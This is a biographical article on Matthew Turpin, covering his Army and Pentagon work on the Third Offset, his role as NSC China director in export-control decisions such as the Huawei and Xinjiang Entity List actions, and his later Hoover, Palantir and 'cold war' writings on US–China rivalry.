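# Matthew Turpin: career in the US Army, the White House and China policy research

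## Army service and the move into China policy, 1991 to 2017

Matthew Turpin is a retired US Army officer who has worked since 2010 on American policy towards the People's Republic of China (PRC). He advised the leaders of the US armed forces on China from 2013 to 2017. In 2018 and 2019 he was Director for China on the White House's National Security Council (NSC) staff, which coordinates foreign and defence policy among government departments. He is now a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, and a senior adviser at the software company Palantir Technologies, and he writes a weekly newsletter on China. While he worked at the Pentagon and the White House, the US government came to see trade in advanced technology with China as a question of military advantage rather than mainly a commercial matter. Turpin takes part in the current debate over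 whether American firms should sell AI chips to Chinese buyers, which grew out of that change.

Under the older policy, called engagement, the United States traded with China for decades in the expectation that growth would bring political liberalisation. The National Security Strategy of December 2017 set out the policy that replaced it, strategic competition, which treats China and Russia as rivals. Part of this competition is economic statecraft, the use of trade, investment, finance and technology rules to reach foreign policy goals. Much of Turpin's later writing is about one form of it, export controls, which require a firm to get a government licence before it sells certain goods or technologies abroad.

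### Soldier and historian

Most of the public information about Turpin's Army years comes from Turpin himself. The fullest short biography is the Hoover Institution's profile page, *Matthew Turpin*. The Hertog Foundation biography, ITIF's *Matthew Turpin*, FPRI's *Matt Turpin* and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Matt Turpin* repeat its sentences almost word for word, so they don't independently confirm it. Turpin gives his reasons and impressions in CBS News' *China expert Matt Turpin on Beijing's strategic objectives*, a 2021 interview with Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA. He was recalling them after the policy change he described had already happened.

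Turpin entered the US Military Academy at West Point in the summer of 1991, a few months after the Gulf War, from a high school in Southern California. He had no real experience of the military. He told Morell that West Point was much easier to get into than the Naval or Air Force academies because few people where he lived wanted to go to upstate New York. He served for more than 22 years, in combat units in the United States, Europe and the Middle East. The Hoover Institution profile gives no unit names or dates for these postings, but the total is consistent with a commission in 1995, after the academy's four-year course, and retirement in 2017. The Wire China, a business news magazine, gives his final rank as lieutenant colonel.

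He also earned a master's degree in American history at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and taught history at West Point as an assistant professor. This is a regular Army route. UNC's *Soldier Scholars Bridge the Classroom and Battlefield* profiles a captain who had served in Afghanistan, Jordan and Kosovo and came to Chapel Hill in 2016 for a history degree before going to West Point to teach cadets about twentieth-century warfare.

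None of this training concerned China. Turpin told Morell that he "wouldn't necessarily be called a classic China hand", a phrase that usually means someone who has learned the language, lived in the country and brought that knowledge to policy. He had focused on US policy and on the country's security and foreign interests, and he turned to China because Beijing was beginning to pose some of the most important challenges to those interests. He still reads Communist Party speeches as a historian, assuming that leaders who keep repeating an idea believe it, though he grants that China watchers disagree about how far the party's aims reach.

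### Pacific Command, 2010 to 2013

In 2010 the Army let Turpin choose between serving at the Pentagon as a liaison officer for Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, and serving as a war planner at Pacific Command in Honolulu. He took the Honolulu post, calling it "a pretty easy choice". The Obama administration was just starting its "rebalance" of diplomatic and military effort towards Asia, which Turpin did not claim to have foreseen, and Pacific Command had to carry out the military part.

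Turpin was Chief of Crisis Planning at Pacific Command, the largest of the regional commands that direct US forces from all the services. Crisis planners start work when something has already happened or is about to, whereas much military planning is slow preparation for wars that may never come. They establish which forces are close enough to act, draw up options for the commander, and turn the one he picks into orders, often within days.

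In March 2011 an earthquake off Japan caused a tsunami and a nuclear accident. Turpin recalls that the American and Japanese governments had been drifting apart, that it was getting harder to see how they would keep operating as an alliance, and that the response to the disaster "reset" the relationship. He watched commanders in Honolulu and Americans on the ground in Japan make the alliance work, and concluded that it could also begin to deal with a more assertive Beijing. He gives this as the reason he did not return to the regular Army.

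In that post he also learned about what he calls "our military challenge". According to *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021), written for the RAND Corporation, American planners in those years saw that China had anti-ship missiles, anti-satellite weapons, submarines, and air defences able to threaten aircraft hundreds of miles from its coast. The United States had been able to send forces almost anywhere without interference since the end of the Cold War, but it could no longer count on doing so near China.

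### The Joint Staff and the Third Offset

Turpin moved to the Pentagon in 2013 and spent four years on the Joint Staff, which works for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The chairman is the president's senior military adviser and commands no troops, so his China adviser works through briefings and arguments. Turpin says he was "running China's strategy" there, under two chairmen, Generals Martin Dempsey and Joseph Dunford, and two vice chairmen, Admiral James Winnefeld and General Paul Selva. The Hoover Institution more modestly calls him "an advisor" to the chairman and vice chairman. Gentile and colleagues write that he worked for Winnefeld and was later Selva's assistant. Their history is the best outside record of his Pentagon work and supports the link to the vice chairmen, but the only sources for his work under Dempsey and Dunford are his own account and the biographies.

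He was also assigned to help Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from May 2014 to July 2017, with the Defense Innovation Initiative. Secretary of Defense Chuck Hagel launched the programme on 15 November 2014 with a memo that called for "innovative ways to sustain and advance our military superiority" and put Work in charge. Hagel argued that China and Russia had been investing in weapons to blunt the United States' technological edge while it fought in Iraq and Afghanistan. Work called his response the Third Offset Strategy, and for a time its official name was the Defense Innovation Initiative.

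An offset uses technology to cancel an opponent's advantage in something else. In the 1950s the United States relied on nuclear weapons to make up for the Soviet bloc's larger armies. From the mid-1970s, when Soviet nuclear forces had caught up, the Pentagon turned to guided weapons, stealth aircraft and better sensors. By 2014 other countries had those too. Brimley (2014), a think-tank scholar who had written with Work, asked in his congressional testimony, *The Third Offset Strategy*, how the US military can deter and defeat an adversary whose guided weapons match its own. He called China the "pacing threat", the country closest to posing that problem in practice. The historical argument was weaker than its users made it sound because, as Gentile and colleagues point out, the earlier offsets never faced the Soviet invasion they were meant to stop, so nobody knows whether they would have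 worked.

Work and two aides, Greg Grant and Ylli Bajraktari, divided the effort into five parts:

- treat China and Russia as competitors
- write new operational concepts
- encourage new technology
- test ideas in wargames
- decide which capabilities to reveal for deterrence and which to conceal for war

The Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel, a group of senior officials, met every quarter to push the plan through the Pentagon. Grant directed the panel, according to Small Wars Journal's *Interview with Greg Grant* (2025). Well-placed lieutenant colonels, colonels and their civilian equivalents prepared its business in a working group known as the Breakfast Club. Turpin had the right rank for the Breakfast Club, but Gentile and colleagues do not place him in either group, and the evidence does not support calling him a designer of the programme.

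AI and autonomy were the largest part of Work's version of the plan. A study by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on science, convinced him that autonomous systems would be a key component of any new offset. He reasoned that China and Russia now meant to win by attacking the networks that connect American sensors, commanders and weapons. If AI helped those networks interpret the battlefield sooner than the enemy could, American forces would decide and strike faster. CNA's *AI and Autonomy Opportunities and Challenges* adds human-machine collaboration to the list of central investments and notes that the Defense Department had paid for most of the technology in the first two offsets. AI, by contrast, was coming from commercial firms, many of which had little interest in military customers. Project Maven, which Work set up in April 2017, used machine learning to sort through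 drone footage from Iraq and Syria. Google helped until a protest by its employees made the company reluctant to continue.

The argument that can be traced to Turpin is about technology leaking out. He explained it to RAND's researchers in a June 2019 interview, using the example of Teddy Ruxpin, a talking toy bear from the 1980s. He said the United States had blocked its export to the Soviet Union because Soviet engineers could have learned from its electronics. By the mid-2010s, such a ban would have been pointless because the Chinese would be supplying the components. Gentile and colleagues cite only Turpin for the story, but his reasoning holds even if the bear was never on a control list. An export control works at the border of the country that makes the product, so it does little against a rival whose own factories are part of the supply chain.

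They cite the same interview for the point that American technology firms preferred commercial contracts to Pentagon ones and might willingly spread technologies with military uses to foreign markets. In a footnote, they also cite it as the source of a remark they attribute in the text only to a "senior official", who said that pulling ahead was nearly impossible "if the Chinese were in the car with us."

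Brimley quoted Ashton Carter, who became secretary of defense in 2015, as saying that the Cold War offset strategy had two components, fielding superior technology and denying it to opponents through export controls and secrecy. The new version had partly neglected the second. Yet Brimley wanted easier exports of defence technology, at least to allies, arguing that advanced technology was already spreading everywhere. Much the same fact made Turpin worry about the supply chain.

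The Third Offset produced little hardware in its short life. Coletta (2017), in *Navigating the Third Offset Strategy*, found that it had no impressive success before the 2016 election, and that Republicans in Congress worried even about the Pentagon's spending on its new Silicon Valley office, which was well under $100 million. Hasik (2018), in *Beyond the Third Offset*, doubted the strategy's central bet on AI and autonomy because it was not obvious that they would offset anything, or that the United States would keep a lasting advantage in them. Work and Grant eventually became more pessimistic than Coletta or Hasik. In a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019), they raised the possibility that China was close to carrying out a successful offset strategy against the United States.

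Gentile and colleagues agree that no new set of weapons had offset Chinese or Russian strength. They credit the programme instead with making it acceptable inside the Pentagon to call China a competitor, and say the National Defense Strategy of 2018 adopted much of its thinking, though they concede that nobody can show a direct link. Their account calls for some caution because most of their witnesses had worked on the programme.

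### How officials lost faith in engagement

Turpin's account of the end of engagement covers the same four years. He told CBS News that when Xi Jinping came to power, the United States had been following one strategy for two to two and a half decades. China's economy was growing spectacularly, and this was supposed to lead to greater freedom, more transparency, a stronger rule of law and some division of powers. Those changes became harder to expect as Xi cemented the party's position. Turpin puts the turning point between late 2013 and the end of the Obama administration, by which time officials had realised that they would probably need a different strategy.

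He also makes an economic argument. China joined the World Trade Organization before it was a market economy, on a commitment to keep reforming. He said that reform tapered off while the state kept intervening and subsidising, and that American manufacturing suffered. By early 2016 economists were writing about the resulting "China Shock". He gave little weight to the usual reply that consumers gained from cheaper goods, because he thought slightly lower prices did not make up for lost livelihoods. He considered Made in China 2025, the industrial plan Beijing announced in 2015, even worse. He took it to mean that China would now apply the methods it had used in textiles and simple electronics to high-value manufacturing, on which the prosperity of the United States, Japan, South Korea and Europe depended.

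Gentile and colleagues broadly support this account but describe a more divided government. In 2014 the idea of China as a strategic competitor was still "somewhat heretical". Parts of the intelligence agencies were beginning to accept it, but according to Work and others, the White House refused to let officials describe China as a potential adversary until the end of Obama's term. Even Winnefeld, the first vice chairman Turpin served under, had once told reporters not to push China. He later said the military had "stuck its head in the sand" during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

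The administration also wanted engagement to secure Beijing's help with North Korea's nuclear programme and with territorial disputes in the South China Sea, and neither goal depended on liberalisation. An official who valued engagement for those reasons could accept every fact on Turpin's list and still want to keep the policy, so Turpin's case is strongest against the argument that engagement would bring political change.

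By the summer of 2016, Carter and Dunford were telling Congress that US relations with Moscow and Beijing were competitive. Turpin sees continuity between that testimony and what the Trump administration did next. He counts Penny Pritzker, Obama's commerce secretary, among the officials who were already studying the harm done by Chinese industrial policy. Turpin retired from the Army in the summer of 2017, around the time Work left the Pentagon. While on his final leave, he interviewed with Pritzker's successor, Wilbur Ross, for the post that took him to the White House the following January.

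## China policy at the White House and the Commerce Department, 2018 to 2019

Turpin started work in January 2018, about six months after he left the Army, as both Director for China on the NSC staff and senior adviser on China to Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross. In practice this was one job, because the Commerce Department hired him and lent him to the White House on detail, a temporary assignment to another agency. He told CBS News that he was on detail for all but the first and last two weeks.

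The NSC staff borrows many of its people this way, but the lending department mattered in Turpin's case because Commerce both promotes American exports and controls them, through its Bureau of Industry and Security. Nazak Nikakhtar, acting head of the bureau under Trump, later said that career officials found it hard to shift from promoting exports to restricting them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Former Biden, Trump Officials Say More Actions Expected to Constrain China Tech* (2024). Turpin thought national security officials gave Commerce too little attention, and called it "an absolutely critical department". As a White House official on its payroll, he was well placed to bring security arguments into the department, though there is no public account of what he advised Ross.

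Turpin left the National Security Council in August 2019. The month comes from a single source, an undated conference biography, but it fits the dates of two colleagues, Elnigar Iltebir and Liza Tobin. Both became NSC directors for China in July 2019, according to a University of Maryland event notice (CISSM's *Dr. Elnigar Iltebir is a Professional Staff Member at the United States*) and Tobin's CV (Bold.pro's *Liza Tobin*). Turpin therefore served for about 20 months, and by the end he was probably not the only person with his title. The Wire China's *Matt Turpin on Trump Tariffs and Taiwan* (2025) slightly overstates both the length of his service and his rank in describing "a two-year stint as the National Security Council's China chief".

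### What an NSC director does

A director is a working-level official on the NSC staff. When a question involves several departments, such as whether to restrict the sale of a technology, the director writes a paper setting out the problem and the options and calls a meeting of officials from those departments. If they agree, the director records the decision and checks that each department carries out its share. If they don't, the question goes to the Deputies Committee, made up of the departments' second-ranking officials, then to the cabinet secretaries and, if necessary, to the president. A director can influence which questions come up and how the paper presents the options, but has no authority to choose among them.

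Tobin's CV, which she wrote herself, gives a sense of the volume of work. It lists more than a dozen policy processes on the PRC, involving State, Defense, Treasury, Commerce and other departments, and says she proposed agendas for Deputies Committee meetings. In August 2019, McCarthy described the same two tasks in *White House appoints Uygur-American Elnigar Iltebir to top China policy advisory job*: advising the president and senior White House officials, and coordinating how departments carry out the policy. Turpin's biographies match this. The one from the 21st Century China Center at the University of California San Diego describes him as "managing the inter-agency effort" on China policy. The conference biography adds that he led several negotiations with other governments but names none of them.

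Turpin's superior was Matt Pottinger, the senior director for Asia, who had reported from China for Reuters and *The Wall Street Journal* before serving as a Marine in Iraq and Afghanistan. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's official biography, *Matt Pottinger* (2021), credits him with leading the administration's shift on China policy. The deputy national security adviser and the national security adviser ranked above Pottinger. The United States Studies Centre in Sydney calls Turpin the NSC's "Director for Asia" in a heading, but its text and his other biographies call him Director for China. The heading is almost certainly a mistake, and it risks confusing his post with Pottinger's.

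### Policies from before and during his time in office

Two of the policies most closely associated with the Trump administration's shift on China had begun before Turpin arrived. Several others took shape while he was in office, but there is little public evidence of his role in them.

| Measure | Date | Was Turpin in office? | Public evidence of his part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the Section 301 investigation | August 2017 | No | None |
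| National Security Strategy | December 2017 | No | None |
| Tariffs on Chinese goods | From July 2018 | Yes | None |
| Export Control Reform Act | August 2018 | Yes | None |
| Huawei's addition to the Entity List | May 2019 | Yes | None |
| Pressure to stop a Dutch chipmaking machine going to China | 2018 to 2019 | Yes | Indirect |
| Listing of Chinese surveillance and AI firms | October 2019 | No | Press report of a part in discussions that year |

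Turpin may have contributed to measures even where there is no evidence that he did, because a director's papers go to superiors and are released, if at all, under someone else's name. But without that evidence, nobody can credit him with a measure just because it happened while he was there.

According to Turpin, H. R. McMaster, the national security adviser, led the policy process that produced the National Security Strategy in December 2017, with strategic competition with Moscow and Beijing as its principal focus. Turpin's job was to help turn the strategy into instructions that departments would follow.

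Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative investigate unfair foreign practices and respond to them, including with tariffs. Turpin (2023) summarised the four findings of the Section 301 investigation into China in his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Foreign Competitive Threats to American Innovation and Economic Leadership*. Beijing used joint-venture rules and opaque approvals to press American firms to hand over technology, stopped them from negotiating on market terms, directed Chinese investors towards American companies in key sectors, and supported economic espionage by agents and hackers. The Trade Representative's office published the findings on 22 March 2018, about two months after Turpin joined the White House, and they were the basis for the tariffs that began that July. He had arrived early enough to have commented on drafts or on the tariffs,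 but another office ran the investigation and he has not claimed it as his own work.

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act as part of the annual defence bill, which Trump signed on 13 August 2018. Until then, export controls had depended on a 1979 law that a speaker at a later U.S. Senate hearing called "moribund", because presidents kept it going only by renewing an emergency declaration every year. The new act gave the Bureau of Industry and Security a permanent legal basis. The same defence bill barred the government from contracting with the Chinese firms Huawei, ZTE and Hikvision. Turpin explained that ban in Federal News Network's *After the Huawei and ZTE bans, what's next for China trade policy* and traced it to work that Congress had begun around 2012, without mentioning any role of his own.

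The Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on the Entity List in May 2019. Stech Ferek and FitzGerald (2019) reported for *The Wall Street Journal* that the department soon made an exception to let some American customers keep getting support, and in August extended it by another 90 days. Ross said the extra time would prevent disruption while customers moved away from Huawei's products. Small rural phone companies depended on its equipment. Turpin later argued that restrictions could still hurt Huawei. He said all suppliers build 5G equipment to one global standard, so they compete on price and scale, and Chinese firms could undercut others by 20 to 40 per cent. But if the United States cut off the chips that the standard requires, that price advantage wouldn't matter, because Huawei couldn't build a working base station. His argument depends on how tightly Washington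 controls the chips, and the 2019 exceptions show that listing Huawei didn't by itself determine that.

Turpin's involvement is most plausible in the case of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength to print the circuits on the most advanced chips. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines and needed a Dutch licence to export them, so American officials had to persuade the Dutch government. Alper, Sterling and Nellis (2020) reported in *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* that the campaign began in 2018 and included at least four rounds of talks. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied the Dutch government, and White House officials shared a classified intelligence report with the prime minister. ASML's licence expired on 30 June 2019. On 18 July Charles Kupperman, the deputy national security adviser, raised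 the sale with the Dutch, who did not renew the licence.

Alan Estevez, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security under President Biden, told The Wire China that Pottinger "and people around him" had stopped the sales. Turpin handled China under Pottinger throughout the campaign and, according to the conference biography, led negotiations with foreign governments, so he probably had some part in it. But Estevez didn't name him, and the people Reuters identified were much more senior.

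### How companies get onto the Entity List

The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which controlled goods may not be sold without a licence. The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on it. Commerce chairs the committee, and the other regular members are State, Defense and Energy. Treasury joins where appropriate, but the NSC staff has no seat.

The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that an organisation has been involved in activities against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. This is a much lower standard than proof in court. A majority vote can add a name, but removing or changing one requires a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list. The bureau then publishes a rule in the Federal Register,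 the government's official journal, and under the 2018 act it doesn't have to invite public comment first.

The listing of October 2019 followed this procedure. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), which took effect on 9 October, added 28 Chinese organisations. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang, the region in north-west China where most Uyghurs live: the regional public security bureau, 18 local bureaus under it and a police college. The other eight were companies. Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang* described their businesses:

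- Hikvision and Dahua, world leaders in video surveillance, with more than 34,000 and 16,000 employees
- SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, which develop AI
- iFlytek, which makes voice recognition software
- Xiamen Meiya Pico, which specialises in forensic data analysis
- Yixin, a nanotechnology company

The committee acted on foreign policy grounds and did not cite a military threat. It found that the organisations had been implicated in human rights abuses during a campaign of "repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. It judged that the police bodies were carrying out the activities it objected to and that the companies were "enabling" those activities. The notice doesn't specify what any company had supplied or done, so readers cannot check the case against each of the eight companies.

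From that day, anyone sending the 28 organisations an item covered by the American export regulations needed a licence, even for ordinary goods that would normally need none. This applied whether the listed organisation was the buyer, a middleman or the final user. The bureau would presume denial of applications for almost everything, but promised to review a few categories case by case, including consumer goods and medical products that protect against chemical or biological agents. Goods already on their way could still be delivered.

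ESPN's April 2022 article on Joe Tsai, the Alibaba co-founder who owns the Brooklyn Nets basketball team, reported that Turpin took part in discussions in 2019 about which Chinese companies to put on the list. This is the most specific public evidence of his work on any measure from his White House years. Such discussions fit a director's job, since departments have to debate names before their representatives vote. But he had no vote, and he had been gone for about two months when the October rule came out. His participation also doesn't show which firms he wanted to add or whether he succeeded. Besides Huawei, the additions made while he was in office included five Chinese organisations on 24 June (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2019).

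Ross said the October listing would ensure that American technologies "are not used to repress defenseless minority populations". A listing alone can't ensure that, because the companies could still sell to Chinese police, use components they already had and buy from suppliers outside the reach of American rules. The bureau can also still license sales of American technology to a listed company. Estevez said the list exists to deny access to American technology, not to put companies out of business. He hadn't expected listed companies to change their behaviour, though a few did and were removed from the list.

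### Joining economic and security policy

Turpin thought the policy had to change because the United States had for too long treated economic policy and national security policy as "existing in separate worlds", as he told CBS News. Trade officials handled subsidies and market access, while defence officials handled missiles and ships. China used commercial and financial means to compete with the United States, so he thought Washington had to use them too. The administration's slogan was "economic security is national security".

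In his 2023 Senate testimony, Turpin argued that American forces deter larger or better-placed opponents by having better equipment, which they have because American companies make technological breakthroughs that the US military and its allies get to use first. If the PRC obtains the same technology by theft or pressure, the company loses sales and the military loses its lead. Turpin therefore regards the commercial and military losses as results of a single campaign, which a trade negotiation or a criminal trial can address only in part. He had voiced concern about technology leaking out while at the Pentagon, and in the testimony he used it to argue for changing how the government is organised.

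Turpin's strongest examples for his claim that the new approach continued Obama-era thinking are two attempted takeovers. In September 2015 a Chinese customer, San'an, cancelled a large order from Aixtron, a German maker of chip equipment, and Aixtron's share price fell. In May 2016 a Chinese investment fund with financial links to San'an offered to buy the company. President Obama blocked the deal that December. In September 2017 Trump blocked the purchase of Lattice Semiconductor, an American chip company, by a private equity fund whose money came from the Chinese state. Both decisions came before Turpin reached the White House. The attention that Penny Pritzker's Commerce Department gave to Chinese industrial policy also supports his claim. But the claim fits particular officials and deals better than it fits the Obama White House as a whole, which to the end resisted calling China a potential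 adversary.

Turpin told the senators that the harm done by Chinese theft and pressure exceeds what Americans gain from economic ties with China. He cited a commission's estimate that intellectual property theft, mostly by the PRC, causes losses of more than $300 billion a year. He gave no figure for the gains, so his evidence doesn't show that the harm is greater. The mechanism he describes doesn't depend on this comparison, because a technology can be too dangerous to sell even if trade as a whole is profitable.

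In the same testimony, nearly four years after leaving the NSC staff, Turpin described the government's responses, which it had been his job to coordinate, as "episodic and uncoordinated". He was still asking for closer coordination among law enforcement, intelligence agencies, trade negotiators and the Defense Department.

Later officials have mostly accepted the diagnosis. Estevez said the first Trump administration had been "on that same path" as Biden's, and pointed to the Huawei controls and the ASML case. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, was more critical in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026). He agreed that the relationship had a deeply competitive element but thought much of the policy response was poor, because the administration had invested too little at home, damaged its alliances and paid too little attention to technology. He agreed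 with his colleagues Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner that the United States was being "confrontational without being competitive". Sullivan had an interest in drawing this contrast because he was defending the policy that followed. His complaints are mainly about budgets, alliances and presidential priorities, over which an NSC director has little control. He exempted the block on ASML's machines from his criticism, saying it had pioneered the kind of restriction that the Biden administration then applied to semiconductors more widely.

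## Hoover, Palantir and the argument that a cold war has begun

After leaving the White House in August 2019, Turpin became a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution and an adviser at Palantir, and he still holds both posts. Neither start date is clear, but he had joined Hoover by July 2021, and the author's note to his November 2021 essay in The Wire China lists both posts. *Former White House China director Matt Turpin on US-China relations*, a podcast episode carried by Audible and recorded shortly before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in about May 2026, introduces him with both titles. ITIF and the Hertog Foundation still listed both in August and September 2026, but the podcast is better evidence because organisations often leave old biographies online.

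A visiting fellow is a scholar or former official who joins a research institution for a limited, renewable term and often keeps another job. Fellows write and speak under the institution's name, but it does not necessarily share their views.

At Palantir, Turpin advises the chief executive. His main task is to help the company notice and adapt to geopolitical changes in North America, Europe and Asia, according to the conference biography that says when he left government. The 21st Century China Center calls him both "senior counselor" and senior adviser on the same page, probably for the same job. Spirit of America, a charity that works alongside American troops and diplomats, has also posted his biography, but this doesn't show that he has a position there, because organisations also post biographies of people who have only spoken at an event.

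### The newsletter

Turpin's most regular work is *China Articles*, a free weekly newsletter about the activities of the Chinese Communist Party. The Reletter directory counts 179 issues, and The Wire China describes the newsletter's readers as government officials and China watchers. Each issue opens with Turpin's commentary, followed by a list of articles from other publications under the heading "Must read".

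The commentary is informal and often covers subjects other than China. In *I'll Remember You*, from the summer of 2026, Turpin told the story of Kui Lee, a Coast Guard veteran and musician whom Elvis Presley honoured at a charity concert in 1973. He used it to remind readers, as the United States turned 250, that Americans come from every background. The first article on his list was a *Foreign Affairs* essay arguing that Beijing's export strategy will keep poor countries poor.

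Some issues contain testable predictions. Turpin wrote *It's the End of the World as We Know It* on 28 February 2026, the day American strikes on Iran began. Washington and Beijing had just announced that Trump would visit China from 31 March to 2 April, and Turpin warned that the fighting might change the plan. Trump and Xi met more than a month later than planned. Turpin also expected Xi to do nothing for Iran's leader, because Beijing had not "lifted a finger" for its other allies when the United States went after them.

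In *Escuchando Música Bailable*, from about July 2026, Turpin started from a Reuters report on Youlin Chen, a Chinese-born American. PRC security forces had seized Chen nearly two years earlier, while he was visiting family and lecturing at two universities, and interrogators had questioned him more than 100 times. Turpin concluded that the Chinese Communist Party detains Americans of Asian ancestry to silence them and to warn the wider diaspora that it must choose a side. The report supports the facts of the detention, but the motive is Turpin's interpretation.

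*Long Read Contemplating a Deal*, published by the investment firm Marcellus, quotes a commentary in which Turpin explained why Trump might seek an agreement with Beijing. He wrote that Trump appealed to voters mainly by promising better deals than anyone else could get, whereas other presidents had presented themselves as steady guardians of the existing order.

### What Turpin means by a cold war

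Turpin's longest-running argument since he left government is that the United States and the PRC are already in a cold war. He made it in *Yes, This Is a Cold War*, which The Wire China published on 14 November 2021. He was answering Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist and former Pentagon official, who had just called the comparison lazy and dangerous in *The New York Times*. Turpin repeated the argument in an op-ed for The Hill, *China's spy balloon*, after a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. That September he defended it against Nye and three other scholars, Patricia Kim, Jessica Chen Weiss and Eun A Jo, in a written debate for the Brookings Institution, *Should the US pursue a new Cold War with China?*

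Turpin distinguishes the Cold War, the contest between Washington and Moscow from 1947 to 1991, from a lower-case cold war, a condition that can recur. In a cold war, two countries are deeply hostile to each other's view of the world, but each recognises that it cannot overpower the other, so they avoid direct fighting and compete in every other way. According to Brookings' transcript of the live debate on 7 September, he drew on George Orwell, who had argued just after the first atomic bombs fell that such weapons would make the countries that had them unconquerable.

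Nye agreed that the United States and China are in a cold war if the term means intense, prolonged competition, but he thought the comparison with the Soviet Union would mislead policymakers. Weiss and Jo rejected even Turpin's definition. They did not think the rivalry extended across all domains, because the two countries still depend on each other in trade, science and culture.

Much of the 2021 essay is therefore about whether the first Cold War was as different as people remember. Turpin argues that it was economic as well as military, since the United States and its allies used trade agreements, export controls and the dollar against Moscow. The two superpowers also did not control every other country. France built its own nuclear force, West Germany pursued its own opening to the east, and China broke with the Soviet Union. These examples show that a contest with many independent players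 can still be a cold war.

Turpin is less convincing on economic ties. He points out that the Soviet Union depended on selling oil by the 1970s, and argues that American and Saudi efforts to push down the price in the 1980s hastened its collapse. He adds that China is less connected to the West than it looks, because the United States and Europe have banned arms sales to it since 1989 and Beijing keeps foreign companies out of much of its internet. But sharing an oil market doesn't make the two cases similar in scale. Kim put trade between the United States and China at a record $700 billion in 2022, while Nye said the Soviet Union had traded virtually nothing with the United States.

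Turpin also makes an argument that does not depend on scale. He says trade stabilizes relations only when countries share broad interests and respect the same rules. Otherwise each is tempted to use the other's dependence as a weapon. Weiss cited the war in Ukraine in reply. She thought China had held back from giving Russia more material help because its economic officials feared damage to their own economy. Kim, who also values economic ties, conceded that they had not stopped Beijing from using economic pressure on American allies. These ties seem to have restrained China in some cases and given it leverage in others, so no general rule settles the disagreement.

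### Whether Beijing sees the United States as a threat

Turpin had lost faith in engagement while he was at the Pentagon, and in these later writings he also explains how it looked from Beijing. Americans thought that trade and exchanges reassured China, he argues, but party leaders saw an attempt to weaken their monopoly on power. The rule of law, independent civil society and limited government are dangerous to a Leninist party, which cannot survive if it shares power. Uprisings against other authoritarian governments and divisions within the party near the end of Hu Jintao's rule persuaded its leaders to act.

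Turpin's main evidence is Xi's first speech to the party's Central Committee, on 5 January 2013. Xi told members to study the fall of the Soviet Communist Party, said that capitalism was bound to die out, and called on them to prepare for a long period of cooperation and conflict between the two systems. Kim replied that Xi was mainly urging colleagues not to lose faith and expected the process to take "tens of generations". Weiss and Jo thought such language was meant to secure loyalty at home and was a poor guide to what Beijing would do abroad. The speech shows that Xi expected a long rivalry, but it doesn't by itself establish that the party had begun to wage a cold war. Turpin did not address Kim's reading in his closing comment.

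Turpin's descriptions of engagement are also in tension. In the Brookings debate he wrote that threatening the party "was not our aim". Seven months earlier, in The Hill, he had written that the policy's purpose was to turn the PRC into something like a multi-party system, and that the party had correctly identified this purpose. If so, the party's fear was partly a response to American policy, and a different policy might reduce it. Weiss and Jo argued along these lines. They granted that reassurance might never remove the party's insecurity, but said that this insecurity had risen and fallen over time.

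Turpin doubts that American restraint would help much, because he thinks the existence of successful liberal societies threatens the party whatever Washington intends. Taiwan, for example, shows people in China that a Chinese society can prosper without the party. He adds that the party sees more threats as it grows more powerful.

Nye's history of the relationship weakens the first half of that answer. He pointed out that the United States and China fought each other for about 20 years, then worked together against the Soviet Union for another 20, and then built close economic ties, all while the same party governed China. The party's ideology can't explain those changes. China's growing power explains more of them, which means Turpin's case depends less on the nature of the party than he suggests.

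### Does the label make conflict likelier?

Weiss and Jo's most serious charge was that fatalism makes a cold war, or even armed conflict, more likely. They argued that American officials who assume that hostility is total will treat every Chinese gain as an American loss, cut ties that benefit both countries and drive away allies who don't want to choose sides. Beijing, they argued, will then respond in kind.

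Turpin replied that his opponents were confusing a condition, cold war, with a strategy. Containment was the strategy the United States chose for one cold war, and a different rival would require a different strategy. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the term commits Washington to repeating its policy toward the Soviet Union, but it doesn't address Weiss and Jo's worry about what people do once they accept the description. Hostility between governments depends partly on what each believes about the other, so declaring a cold war can deepen it.

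His stronger reply is that denial is dangerous too, because ambiguity and miscalculation grow when leaders pretend the rivalry doesn't exist. At the live debate he described the first Cold War as a success because Washington and Moscow set limits on their competition, looked for strategic stability and never fought each other directly. Weiss welcomed this version, but said most people who use the phrase use it to shut down alternatives. Kim had noted in her essay that the proxy wars of that period left millions dead, which weakens it as a model even if the superpowers avoided a direct war.

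Turpin's wording is sometimes looser than his definition. In The Hill he wrote that Beijing "is waging a cold war against us", which makes the cold war sound like a Chinese campaign rather than a condition both countries are in. At Brookings he said both countries bore responsibility. None of the participants offered evidence of how the label itself had changed policy, so the danger Weiss and Jo describe and Turpin's claim about denial are both plausible but unproven.

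### What he wants Washington to do

Turpin draws fairly general policies from the argument. He wants leaders to tell the public what the rivalry with China will cost, build agreement between the parties, and reconsider trade, immigration, welfare programmes, defence spending and research in light of the rivalry. He wrote in The Hill that the alternatives are capitulation or a war between nuclear powers.

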